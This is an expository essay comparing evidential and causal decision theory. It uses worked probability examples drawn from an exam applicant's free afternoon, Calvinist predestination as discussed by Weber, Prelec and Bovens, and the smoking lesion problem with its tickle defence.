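# Treating one's own decision as evidence about one's type

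## How a choice can be evidence about the person who makes it

People are often unsure about settled facts about themselves. A man may not know whether he carries a hereditary disease, or whether he has the willpower to keep a promise to his doctor. A believer in predestination may not know whether God has chosen her for salvation. Some of these facts make certain choices more likely, and a person's choice is then evidence about the fact. The person choosing can use that evidence as well as any onlooker can. Someone who pours a third drink after resolving to have one has learned something about himself, even if pouring the drink did not cause the trait it revealed.

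Decision theorists, who study how a person should choose when the results are uncertain, disagree about whether people should consider this sort of evidence when choosing. Three terms help explain the disagreement. A person's *type* is a fact about them that is already settled when they choose, that they are unsure of, and that makes some choices more likely than others. The *desirable world* is the possibility they hope is actual, among those they cannot rule out, such as the one in which they are healthy or saved. An act is *diagnostic* of a state when it is evidence of that state, whether or not the act also affects the state.

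An act can serve one purpose and also be evidence of something unrelated. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which may be a way to put off work and also a sign that the air in the room is bad. If so, should someone worried about the air avoid looking at cat pictures?

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest *news value*, which is how good a world one can expect given the news that one does it. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* traces the view to Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Ahmed (2021) defends it in *Evidential Decision Theory* and summarizes it as thinking about what your decisions reveal instead of what they cause. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose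 the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probabilities of anything the act cannot affect. The two views usually agree, because most acts that are good news are good news because of their effects. They disagree about acts that are evidence of the agent's type.

### The sealed result

An applicant sat a licensing exam last month. The examiners marked her paper yesterday, and the result is in a sealed envelope that she may open tomorrow morning. She can spend this afternoon working or take it off, but neither choice can change her mark. Earlier applicants had the same free afternoon and didn't know their results either. Those who had passed took it off 30 per cent of the time, and those who had failed took it off 60 per cent of the time, presumably because people with the habits needed to pass an exam are also more likely to keep working when they have a free afternoon.

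Before she thinks about the afternoon at all, she gives herself even odds of having passed. Picture two hundred applicants like her, a hundred of whom passed. Thirty of the successful ones take the afternoon off, and so do sixty of the unsuccessful ones, so that among the ninety people at leisure only one in three has passed. Of the 110 who work, seventy have passed, which is about 64 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figures:

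P(passed | off) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/3

P(passed | work) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 7/11, or about 0.64

A quicker way to get the same result is to use the *likelihood ratio* of an act, which is its probability in the desirable world divided by its probability in the undesirable one. The ratio is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, for taking the afternoon off and 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, for working. Multiplying the odds she started with by the ratio gives the odds she should have afterwards. Even odds become one to two if she takes the afternoon off and seven to four if she works.

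Suppose that having passed is worth 100 to her, that having failed is worth nothing, and that the afternoon off adds *b* whatever the result. The news value of working is 100 × 7/11, about 63.6. The news value of taking the afternoon off is 100 × 1/3 + *b*, about 33.3 + *b*. An applicant who follows EDT therefore works unless the afternoon is worth more than about 30 to her. An applicant who follows CDT keeps the probability of having passed at one half for both acts, because neither act affects whether she passed. She compares 50 + *b* with 50 and takes the afternoon off if it is worth anything to her.

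The gap between the two answers comes from a single term. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the theories side by side in a form that makes this plain. Let K stand for the facts that the act does not influence (here, the result in the envelope), and let u(K, a) be how well the act *a* can be expected to turn out if K holds. Then:

EDT: news value of *a* = the sum, over every K, of P(K | a) × u(K, a)

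CDT: expected utility of *a* = the sum, over every K, of P(K) × u(K, a)

An evidentialist weights each possible state by its probability given the act, while a causalist weights it by its unconditional probability. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew this contrast in 1978 under the names "value" and "utility", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, and they held that only the causal quantity is a genuine expected utility. Among the several versions of the causal formula, Brian Skyrms's sorts facts into those the agent may influence and those the agent may not, as in the formula above, and David Lewis's sums over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on the act. The versions give the same result in the applicant's case. A causalist evaluates each act as though something outside the applicant had set it (an *intervention*),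 so the act carries no information about her habits.

A causalist has a simple argument for taking the afternoon off. She has either passed or failed. Taking the afternoon off leaves her with 100 + *b* instead of 100 if she has passed, and *b* instead of 0 if she has failed. One act *dominates* another if it does better in every state that the choice cannot affect, so taking the afternoon off dominates working for any positive *b*.

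Arguments of this form are rightly distrusted. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons before an exam that she will either pass or fail, that not studying is more fun either way, and that she should therefore not study. She forgets that studying raises her chance of passing, in the chapter's example from 20 to 90 per cent. With those probabilities, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6. A causalist will say that the applicant's case is different, because her exam is over and the mark is fixed. An evidentialist will say that it is the same, because her probability of having passed still varies with what she does, so the same column of the table should get more weight in one row than in the other. The chapter notes that each camp accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

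### The rule, its proof and its limits

People who reason in the evidential way seldom work out news values. They more often use a rule of thumb: *do not do what you would be less likely to do in the desirable world* than in the undesirable one. To apply it, the applicant should ask whether she would be less likely to take the afternoon off if she had passed than if she had failed.

With two options and two possible worlds, an act that the rule forbids is always evidence against the desirable world, and the other option is always evidence for it. Let *p* be the probability of the desirable world before the choice, strictly between 0 and 1. Let *g* be the probability of the act in the desirable world and *h* its probability in the undesirable one, with *g* smaller than *h*. The overall probability of the act is then *pg* + (1 − *p*)*h*, a weighted average of *g* and *h*, so it is larger than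 *g*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the desirable world given the act is *pg* divided by that average, which is less than *p*. The other option has probability 1 − *g* in the desirable world and 1 − *h* in the undesirable one. Since 1 − *g* is larger than 1 − *h*, the same steps show that the probability of the desirable world given that option is more than *p*. Both results hold for any such *p*, however small the difference between *g* and *h*.

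The proof needs both options to have some chance of happening. Everitt and colleagues build this into their model as a formal requirement, because an agent who gives an act probability zero cannot ask what would be likely given that act. It also relies on there being just two options. Suppose the applicant distinguishes two ways of working and two ways of not working:

| Act | Probability if she passed | Probability if she failed | Likelihood ratio | Chance of having passed, given the act |
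|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work at her desk | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.43 | 59% |
| Work in the library | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 80% |
| Go for a walk | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Stay in bed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 25% |

The rule forbids the walk and the bed and has no objection to the desk or the library. But the library is far better news than the desk, and the walk is a good deal better news than the bed, and the rule is no help with either comparison. To rank more than two options she has to compare their likelihood ratios. (With more than two possible results, for instance a mark out of a hundred, a single ratio will not do either, and she has to go back to the full average.)

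The rule also leaves out what the acts are worth in themselves. If she values the enjoyment of a walk at 45 and the other options add nothing, the walk has a news value of 40 + 45 = 85, and the library has only 80. An evidentialist then takes the walk, knowing that it is a bad sign, because under EDT the sign is one consideration that others can outweigh.

How much her choice should change her confidence that she passed depends on how unsure she was to begin with. Suppose again that she simply chooses between working and taking the afternoon off, and that the probability of her taking it off is 0.3 if she passed and 0.6 if she failed. From even odds, the evidentialist gives up the afternoon unless it is worth more than about 30. If she was already 95 per cent confident of having passed, working would raise her confidence to 97 per cent and leisure would lower it to 90 per cent, so the threshold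 falls to about 7. If she was 95 per cent confident of having failed, it falls to about 6. The likelihood ratio determines which act is the better sign, but someone who is nearly sure of her type learns little from her own behaviour, so even an evidentialist should give up little for the better sign.

### Imagining oneself in the other world

Few people have records like the applicant's, but they can ask themselves what they would do if they were in a given world. The model of Everitt and colleagues has a hidden state containing information about the agent that the agent cannot access. The model also includes the agent's beliefs about how likely it is to take each act, given each hidden state. When the applicant asks "would I take this afternoon off if I had passed?", she is informally estimating one of those probabilities. She needs the other one as well, so she must also ask whether she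 would take it off if she had failed.

When the applicant imagines having passed, she has to imagine that she has not yet opened the envelope. If she instead pictures herself celebrating, and concludes that successful people take afternoons off, her estimate is about someone who already knows the result.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper on the Aristotelian Society's website, separates predicting from deciding by the reasons that bear on each. A player who predicts that she will lose a game relies on evidence that her opponent is better, while a player who decides to lose relies on what she thinks are good reasons for losing. When the applicant asks what she would do if she had passed, she is making a prediction, so only the first kind of reason is relevant, such as her habits, her record and how tired she tends to be after exams. What a successful person *ought* to do with a free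 afternoon has no bearing on what she would be likely to do, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

An act is good news for the applicant if she is more likely to do it in the good world than in the bad one. She therefore can't find good news just by working out what she would probably do in the good world and doing that. For example, she might check her e-mail before lunch with a probability of 0.9 if she passed and 0.95 if she failed. From even odds, checking lowers her chance of having passed to about 49 per cent, while not checking raises it to 67 per cent. Checking is therefore bad news, even though she would very probably do it in the good world. Conversely, going to the library is the best news in the table above, although only one successful applicant in five goes there.

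The e-mail example should also worry an evidentialist. Doing what nearly everyone does can hardly change the odds, but not doing it can change them a lot, and the direction depends on a difference of five percentage points. If the two estimates were swapped, so that the act had a probability of 0.95 if she passed and 0.9 if she failed, leaving her e-mail unchecked would mean a 33 per cent chance that she passed instead of 67. Probably no one can tell 0.9 from 0.95 by imagining how they would behave. When an act is nearly universal in both worlds, asking "what would I do if I were in that world?" is too imprecise to support a choice.

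A different mistake is to use the frequencies of a population when one knows more about oneself. The applicant's records could have come from a population in which half of all applicants are diligent and half are easygoing. Eighty per cent of the diligent applicants pass, and 20 per cent of the easygoing ones do. Diligent applicants take a free afternoon off 20 per cent of the time and easygoing applicants 70 per cent of the time, whether or not they passed. When the two groups areombined, the frequency of taking the afternoon off is 0.3 among those who passed and 0.6 among those who failed, as in the records.

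Now suppose the applicant knows that she is diligent. She should start from an 80 per cent chance of having passed. Her choice about the afternoon should not change that estimate, because among diligent people those who passed and those who failed take the afternoon off equally often. Her likelihood ratio is 1 for both acts, even though the records are accurate. EDT and CDT then agree that she may take the afternoon off if she wants to. Her knowledge that she is diligent *screens off* the act from the result, and defenders of EDT rely heavily on this when the type is a gene.

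In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) distinguishes two sorts of probability for this reason. An outside observer uses frequencies in past cases, while the chooser uses everything they know, which may include having hated a course in decision theory or feeling an initial pull towards one of the options. The observer's probability is right for the chooser only if none of this private knowledge is relevant to it, which Neal lists as a separate condition that a decision problem has to meet. The applicant cannot simply assume that her problem meets it. An applicant who knows nothing else about herself should use 0.3 and 0.6, but few applicants are in that position.

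Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, goes further and takes the usual definitions of EDT and CDT themselves to be about population averages. Sjölander proposes replacing them with "personal decision theory", on which each agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility for that particular agent. Suppose an act suits six people in ten and harms the other four. If everyone follows the average, they will all do it and four in ten will be harmed, whereas people who each know their own case will all do well. Sjölander proves that if a policy-maker could choose how a whole population makes its decisions, no theory would produce more utility on average than the personal one.

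The proof assumes, however, that the choice of theory affects people only through their acts and that each agent's model of their own case is correct. In Sjölander's framework, a correct model gives probability one to the true result of each act. An applicant with such a model would already know what was in the envelope, so the afternoon could not be evidence of anything. The theorem therefore does not help someone who is unsure of her type, and only such a person faces the problem. It does support the more modest advice to replace the average with one's own case, but only as far as one's knowledge goes.

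### A sign is not a means

Suppose the applicant has made neither mistake. She has thought about herself as honestly as she can and still believes she would take the afternoon off with probability 0.3 if she had passed and 0.6 if she had failed. Should she work?

The main objection is that she would be confusing a sign of a good result with a way of getting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates the distinction with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, but it does not affect the next toss. The entry calls acts *auspicious* if they are signs of a good outcome and *efficacious* if they help to produce one, and maintains that when the two conflict, one should do what is efficacious. An afternoon at the desk is auspicious but improves nothing the applicant cares about. The envelope will contain the same sheet of paper tomorrow,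 and she will have lost an afternoon. In 1981 David Lewis complained, in a passage Isaacs and Levinstein quote, that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" because it has people manage the news they receive about matters they cannot change.

The evidentialist's first reply, as Everitt and colleagues present it, is that an act whose probability varies with the hidden state ought to inform the agent about that state "regardless of causal connection". Bayes' rule contains no term for causes, so the calculation is the same even though the exam result came before the afternoon and the two are linked through the applicant's habits. *Egan and Agents* frames the idea in terms of total evidence. To evaluate an act, one should consider how things will be after doing it, using everything one will then know, including whatever the act itself conveys. An applicant who works this afternoon will, by evening,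 have a 64 per cent chance of having passed. On this view, it would be strange to leave that out when she asks what she can expect if she works.

Isaacs and Levinstein, who think that EDT is mistaken, concede that this has some merit. To know how much utility to expect from an act, one should look at the worlds in which the act occurs, and the probability of a state in those worlds is its probability given the act. The evidentialist can add, as the textbook chapter does on EDT's behalf, that a causalist must sometimes tell people to choose an option they find less desirable, all things considered, than another available to them.

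The answer establishes less than it may seem to, because causalists also accept that the afternoon is evidence. According to Gallow, in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, under orthodox CDT an act can inform the agent about things outside the agent's control, but the agent should not take this information into account when deciding. A causalist can accept the likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.6, and can agree that the applicant ought to be gloomier about the envelope this evening if she has spent the afternoon in the park. Causalists and evidentialists disagree about whether she should let the prospect of that gloom keep her at her desk, and the likelihoods alone cannot settle this, since both sides accept them.

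## The Calvinist who is tempted to a single sin

Seventeenth-century Calvinists faced a version of the applicant's problem in which the sealed result was their eternal fate. Their churches taught *predestination*, the doctrine that God decided before he made the world who would go to heaven and who to hell. In *The Religious Foundations of Worldly Asceticism*, a chapter of his book on the Protestant ethic, the sociologist Max Weber quotes the Westminster Confession of 1647, according to which God chose the saved "without any foresight of faith or good works". On this view, God did not choose people because he foresaw that they would live well, and nothing they did could change his choice.

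Calvinists became known for hard work and strict living. The economist Drazen Prelec (2011), in *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, points out that Calvin's Geneva regulated even dress and haircuts. Yet under the doctrine of predestination, nothing a believer does can affect where he spends eternity, so he would seem free to enjoy himself in the meantime. Weber wanted to know why Calvinists tried so hard to be virtuous anyway.

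### Works as a sign of election

Calvin himself gave believers little reason to study their own conduct. According to Weber, he held that the elect (those whom God has chosen) do not differ outwardly from the damned in this life, and that trying to tell them apart was prying into God's secrets. If he was right, the likelihood ratio of any visible act is close to 1, and a sinner can learn almost nothing about his fate from a sin. Calvin was sure of his own salvation and advised others simply to trust in Christ.

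Most of Calvin's followers needed to know whether they were among the elect. Their ministers told them that they had a duty to believe themselves chosen and to treat doubts as temptations of the devil. The ministers also advised them to work hard at their worldly occupations, because work would drive the doubts away. Good works could not earn salvation, but they came to serve as a sign of election and a means of "getting rid of the fear of damnation".

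In Weber's account, a single sin could matter more to a Calvinist than to a medieval Catholic. The Catholic could confess it, receive absolution and make up for it with good deeds later. The Calvinist had no such remedy, because he treated his conduct as evidence of whether God had transformed his whole character, not as a running total of merits. A lapse was evidence against that transformation, however well he behaved the following week.

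Weber remarks in the endnotes to *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* that fatalism is the only logical consequence of predestination, but that the idea of proving one's faith had the opposite psychological effect. An evidentialist would dispute that fatalism follows. If good conduct is evidence of election, evidential decision theory (EDT) can recommend it even to someone who accepts that it cannot change whether they are elected. The blog post *The Puritans would one-box* (2023) makes this argument and treats the Puritans as early users of EDT who came to it for theological reasons.

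Palombaro (2017), in *The Assurance Debate in Max Weber*, objects that Calvinism never expressed the anxiety about salvation that Weber ascribes to it. Weber warns that he describes religious ideas in an artificially simple and consistent form rarely found in real life. The decision problem doesn't depend on how many Calvinists were anxious, but some explanations of their behaviour do.

### Prelec's general account

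Prelec thinks Calvinism makes visible a mechanism of self-control that everyone uses. He calls it *self-signalling*, which means choosing an act partly because it is good news about one's type. The believer who resists a sin, the former smoker who refuses one cigarette and the nation that funds an inefficient scheme for orphans all care about what the choice would reveal about them. Prelec therefore separates *outcome utility*, the value of what an act causes, from *diagnostic utility*, the value of what it reveals about the chooser.

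A choice can put a hidden characteristic at what Prelec calls "diagnostic risk" if four conditions hold. The choice must not create the characteristic, the person must be uncertain about it, he must be unable to discover it just by thinking, and the characteristic must be able to influence what he does. Election, as Calvin's followers understood it, meets all four conditions.

Three of these conditions are already part of the definition of a type. Prelec adds that thinking cannot reveal the characteristic. The exam applicant who knew that she was diligent learned nothing more about her result from how she spent the afternoon. Likewise, a believer who could recognise saving faith by looking inward would learn nothing more from resisting a temptation. Weber's Calvinists did examine themselves, and some kept written accounts of their sins and their progress in grace. But Calvin had taught them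 to distrust religious feelings, so they looked to their conduct for proof.

Prelec also notes that one choice can be much stronger evidence than the other, as it was with the applicant's e-mail. Suppose a believer gives himself even odds of being among the elect, and that one in a hundred of the elect would give in to a certain temptation, compared with nine in a hundred of the damned. His chance of being elect falls to 10 per cent if he gives in, but rises only to 52 per cent if he resists. Prelec finds the same pattern in the traditional Calvinist view that a virtuous life does not guarantee salvation but a dissolute one proves damnation.

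Prelec is mainly interested in public policy. A society may not know whether it is generous or just until it faces a test, and he suggests that analysts should tell its leaders what each option would reveal about the society, usually without recommending one. Although he does not claim that a sin affects the sinner's fate, he counts the bad news as part of the total utility of sinning, a step that the philosopher Luc Bovens examines.

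### Season, sprinkler, rain and bush

In *A Response to Prelec*, Bovens adapts an example from Judea Pearl's work on causal networks. In California, it rains more in winter and people turn on their sprinklers more in summer, so the season influences both. Rain and a sprinkler both water a bush, with rain supplying most of the water. The bush has a utility of 1 if it flowers and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected utility is the probability that it flowers.

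Bovens makes the influence of the season almost perfect: in winter it nearly always rains and the sprinkler is nearly always off, and in summer it is the other way round. He gives the sprinkler a small effect of 1/6. The bush then flowers with these probabilities:

| | Sprinkler on (sin) | Sprinkler off (no sin) |
|---|---|---|
| Winter, with rain (chosen, bound for heaven) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Summer, without rain (not chosen, not bound for heaven) | 1/6 | 0 |

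Suppose first that a passer-by only *observes* the sprinkler. If it is on, it is almost certainly summer, so it is almost certainly not raining, and the bush has a chance of about 1/6. If it is off, it is almost certainly winter, rain is very likely, and the bush has a chance of about 5/6. Seeing the sprinkler on instead of off lowers the expected utility by 5/6 − 1/6, or 2/3.

Suppose someone *intervenes* by turning the sprinkler on. This raises the bush's chance from 0 to 1/6 in summer and from 5/6 to 1 in winter. The gain is 1/6 in either season, so the person does not need to know the season.

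The Calvinist's case has the same structure as the sprinkler case. Being among God's chosen corresponds to winter, being destined for heaven to rain, and committing the sin to turning on the sprinkler. The utility that depended on the bush is now the believer's own. A believer who sees himself sin can infer that he is almost certainly not chosen, and his expected utility is 2/3 lower than if he had seen himself refrain. Yet the sin raises his utility in either case, from 5/6 to 1 if he is chosen and from 0 to 1/6 if he is not. Bovens concludes that in this simple model sinning is the only rational option. He adds that Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, has the same structure, and he takes the causal side there too.

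The exact value of 1/6 doesn't matter. If the sprinkler's effect is δ, seeing it on lowers expected utility by 1 − 2δ and turning it on raises expected utility by δ, so the two conflict for any δ between zero and one half. A real Calvinist would surely value heaven at much more than five times the pleasure of a sin. If δ is one in a million, the sin is about as bad as news can be, but by Bovens's reasoning the Calvinist should still commit it.

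EDT's answer depends more on how strong the evidence is. In Bovens's table, heaven is worth 5/6 and the sin 1/6, whichever type the believer is. An evidentialist prefers to refrain only if his chance of being chosen is more than 20 percentage points higher when he refrains than when he sins. With the figures of 10 and 52 per cent, he refrains. If he accepted Calvin's view that conduct reveals almost nothing about who is chosen, he would sin.

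Prelec's self-signaller is not quite an evidentialist either. In Bovens's reconstruction, which Bovens admits only approximates Prelec's own definition, the self-signaller adds the gain of 1/6 from sinning to the drop of 2/3 from learning that he has sinned, for a total of −1/2. An evidentialist would use the −2/3 alone, because that figure already includes the pleasure of the sin. Bovens does not object to such a model as a description of how people behave. He compares it to prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities without claiming that they are right to do so.

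### Is a believer's own choice an intervention?

An intervention cuts the link between a type and an act. A passer-by who sees a sprinkler running can infer something about the season, because the season influences whether people turn their sprinklers on. If a visitor sets the sprinkler by tossing a coin, the season no longer influences it. A running sprinkler still waters the bush, but it is no longer evidence about the season.

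Bovens treats a believer who decides to sin like the visitor. But Californians also decide to turn on their sprinklers, and they do it because it is summer. If every decision cut the link to its causes, no one could infer the season from a running sprinkler. Likewise, if election influences what people choose, the believer's decision can be evidence of whether he is elect.

In Calvinist theology, election produces good conduct through the believer's free choices. In the fuller text of the Westminster Confession given in Oregon State University's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism, Part 2*, God renews the wills of the elect and turns them towards the good, "yet so, as they come most freely, being made willing by His grace". Prelec similarly argues that someone who smokes a cigarette at gunpoint learns nothing about his willpower, because only free acts are informative. The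 visitor's coin toss resembles the forced cigarette, but the believer's choice does not, because he acts freely.

A causalist can accept all this. He needs only the premise that sinning has no influence on election, which every party to the dispute accepts, and he can grant that the choice has causes and belongs to the network. Neither a forced sin nor a free one affects the believer's eternal fate. Treating the sin as an intervention isolates what it would bring about, which is a gain of 1/6. The evidentialist will answer that the believer is considering a free sin, that free sins come mostly from the damned, and that he should not evaluate his act as if it gave no evidence of damnation.

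A believer might hope that sinning *because* of Bovens's argument would reveal nothing about whether he is elect, since the elect and the damned can both follow an argument. If so, EDT would allow the sin too. But the theologian Hoornbeek, whom Weber cites in the endnotes to *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, held that election makes people careful and diligent in their duties, and that the elect show this by rejecting fatalism. If he was right, finding the argument for sinning persuasive is itself evidence of damnation.

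So the believer's choice is not literally an intervention, at least if election works as these Calvinists thought. The case for sinning must rest on dominance, like the applicant's case for taking the afternoon off.

### Peace of mind

Bovens nevertheless concedes that abstaining may be rational in real life, because the simple network leaves out some effects of the sin. Calvinists draw conclusions about their salvation from what they do, and those conclusions affect their peace of mind. A believer who sins may spend years afraid of hell. Bovens would add steps to the network after the act, in which the sin changes what the believer thinks about himself and that changes how he feels. If the fear outweighs the 1/6 he gains from the sin, he should abstain.

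This is a causal reason to abstain, even though the fear comes from treating the sin as evidence of damnation. The sin would cause the fear whether or not God had chosen him, and one of the elect who wrongly concluded that he was damned would suffer just as much. If the believer could take a pill that made him forget the sin at once, he would lose Bovens's reason for abstaining, because no fear would follow, but he would still have the evidentialist's reason, since a forgotten sin is still a sign of damnation.

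Weber's phrase about getting rid of fear fits the causal reading. A believer who works hard to feel less afraid is doing something that can cause the result he wants. His behaviour is therefore poor evidence that he was an evidentialist, and *The Puritans would one-box* seems to count him as one too quickly. However, this causal explanation is much weaker if Palombaro is right that Calvinists were not anxious.

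Alaoui and Sandroni (2013), in *Predestination and the Protestant Ethic*, offer another explanation, which does not require Calvinists to confuse signs with means, as some psychologists and philosophers have suspected they do. In their model a believer learns nothing from his choice to save money. Saving only makes his later success or failure in business more informative. In their simplest example he starts with even odds of grace. If he saves little, good and bad luck are equally likely whatever his type, so he learns nothing from his luck. If he saves a lot, he has good luck if he is in grace and bad luck if he is not, so he learns his type for certain. He saves because he would rather know in this life than in the next, even though the news is as likely to be bad as good. This may explain why a Calvinist built up a business, but it gives him a reason to refuse a single sin only if the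 sin would make the later signs harder to read.

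## The gene that causes both smoking and cancer

Decision theorists more often discuss a medical version of the Calvinist's predicament. Suppose smoking is harmless, and smokers get lung cancer far more often than other people only because a lesion tends to cause both the cancer and the habit. Susan believes all this. She would enjoy smoking, she very much wants to avoid cancer, and she does not know whether she has the lesion. Should she smoke?

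This is the *smoking lesion problem*. In reality smoking does cause cancer, but the problem is what someone who believed otherwise should do. Some versions have a gene instead of a lesion. Neal traces such problems back to 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a gene that causes both a horrible disease in middle age and a liking for academic life, and asked whether someone who may have inherited it should go to graduate school. In 1983, the dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* listed "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's. The name refers to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had suggested that a gene might explain why smokers get cancer.

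A numerical example shows why the case looks like a counterexample to EDT. Suppose that 20 per cent of people have the lesion, and that 82 per cent of them smoke, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. Out of a thousand people, 164 of the 200 with the lesion smoke, as do 144 of the 800 without it. So 53 per cent of smokers have the lesion, but only 5 per cent of non-smokers do. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and no one else does, that cancer has a value of −100, and that smoking has a value of 10. Smoking then has a news value of 10 − 53, or −43, and abstaining has a news value of −5, so EDT seems to imply that Susan should abstain. Under CDT, her chance of having the lesion stays at 20 per cent whatever she does, so smoking is worth 10 − 20, or −10, abstaining is worth −20, and she should smoke.

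Nearly everyone agrees with CDT that Susan should smoke, because abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her from cancer. Neal imagines a healthy abstainer asking a smoker with cancer why, if she is so smart, she is dying. The smoker can answer that she has the lesion, through no fault of her own. Neal knows of no one who thinks Susan should abstain, though one participant in *The Smoking Lesion*, an online discussion, insists that people who want to win don't smoke. Another replies that a disposition to smoke is harmless in itself and only correlated with a disposition to get cancer. Ahmed, who defends EDT, also thinks Susan should smoke. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to both theories, reaches the same conclusion. Evidentialists have therefore mostly tried to show that EDT, properly applied, allows her to smoke.

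### The craving

The lesion has to make people smoke somehow, and the most plausible way is by giving them a craving. Suppose that 90 per cent of people with the lesion feel the craving, and 10 per cent of people without it. Of those who feel it, 90 per cent smoke, and of those who don't, 10 per cent smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. (These figures produce the 82 and 18 per cent above.)

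Of the thousand people, 260 feel the craving. Of these, 234 smoke, and 162 of the smokers have the lesion. The other 26 abstain, and 18 of them have the lesion. The proportion with the lesion is therefore 69 per cent among both smokers and abstainers. Among people without the craving, it is 3 per cent in both groups.

| What Susan has noticed | Chance of the lesion if she smokes | Chance of the lesion if she abstains |
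|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 53% | 5% |
| That she has the craving | 69% | 69% |
| That she does not have it | 3% | 3% |

If Susan notices the craving, she already has the bad news about the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence of it. Smoking now has a news value of −59 and abstaining −69, so EDT recommends smoking. EDT also recommends smoking if she notices that she has no craving, provided that she would still enjoy it. The craving screens off the act from the lesion, just as diligence screened off the exam applicant's free afternoon from her result. Philosophers call this kind of inclination a *tickle* and this reply on behalf of EDT the *tickle defence*.

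The defence relies on the words "whether or not they have the lesion". If the lesion also made cravings stronger, so that people with it gave in more often, Susan would have to notice how strong her craving was for the defence to work. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested another difficulty, that the lesion might affect whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports Ahmed's reply that Susan would then be choosing only whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying would not be a sign of the lesion. The post accepts this reply, which seems right because what happens after she tries is no longer her choice.

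Neal suspects that the defence is an afterthought. People judge at once that Susan should smoke, presumably because smoking does no harm, and most would not think to ask about her cravings first. Neal is probably right about the psychology, but the defence is meant to show that EDT gives the right advice, and it could do that even if nobody reasoned this way.

### Beliefs, desires and decision rules

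The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational person always has something like a craving to notice. If Susan is rational, the lesion can make her smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look like the better option. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a *metatickle*. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in formulas, which for Susan come to this:

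1. Given T, the lesion makes no further difference to what she does: P(smoke | T and lesion) = P(smoke | T and no lesion).
2. Independence is symmetrical, so given T, what she does reveals nothing more about the lesion: P(lesion | T and smoke) = P(lesion | T and abstain).
3. Only the lesion connects smoking with cancer, so her chance of cancer, given T, is also the same whichever she does.
4. She knows T, so these are the probabilities she should use.

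EDT and CDT then weight the same outcomes by the same probabilities, and both recommend smoking. Eells's original version also assumed that the common cause screens off its two effects from each other, as the lesion does here. Eells and Sober defend EDT without that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*.

A person's choice depends on their beliefs, their desires and the rule they use to get from these to an act, and the lesion might influence that rule. Eells thought that this could not happen among rational people, because being rational already fixes which rule they use. Ahmed also rejects the possibility. In a passage that Neal quotes, he argues that a realistic lesion would make people smoke whether or not they had heard that smoking was a sign of it. EDT and CDT agree about what people who haven't heard should do, so the lesion must affect them by some route other than their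 decision rule.

Neal answers with a story in which everyone knows that smoking and cancer are correlated. Everyone wants to smoke but wants much more strongly to avoid cancer. Researchers have assigned people at random to smoke or not and found no difference in cancer rates, so everyone also knows that the correlation is not causal. Interviews find that smokers and abstainers have the same beliefs and desires, so the lesion can only influence the rule people use to decide. People with the lesion tend to reason like causalists and smoke, while people without it tend to reason like evidentialists and abstain. Neal adds, against Eells, that many people have plainly made mistakes about decision theory, and kept making them for decades, while trying to be rational.

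Neal thinks Susan should smoke even in this story. If she noticed that people who make what she considers good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, she would hardly start making bad decisions to protect herself.

Neal says that no informative tickle comes before the decision, but Susan might notice which theory she finds convincing, and noticing that would be an informative tickle. If she knew she was an evidentialist, she would already know that she probably didn't have the lesion. She would learn little more from smoking, so EDT would let her smoke. But if evidentialists smoke as well, the correlation in the story disappears. The story therefore works only if people don't find out which rule they follow until they follow it.

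### Not knowing what one wants

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational people, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise someone who "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires" (quoted in Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*).

Partial self-knowledge helps Susan less than one might expect. Suppose she misjudges whether she has the craving one time in twenty, and she now thinks she has it. Her chance of having the lesion is 68 per cent if she smokes and 31 per cent if she abstains, because abstaining suggests that she has misjudged. If she is wrong one time in five, the figures are 64 and 12 per cent, a wider gap than if she had not introspected at all (53 and 5 per cent). With smoking worth 10 and cancer −100, EDT recommends smoking only if the gap is less than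 10 percentage points. The gap is still about 13 points if she is wrong only one time in a hundred, so EDT recommends abstaining even then.

Ahmed suggests that someone who does not know her own desires could not use a decision theory, but *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* calls this a confusion. EDT requires Susan to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she might do that every time without being able to say what they are. Huttegger replies that a theory can guide her only if she has access to what goes into the calculation, though this access need not be conscious.

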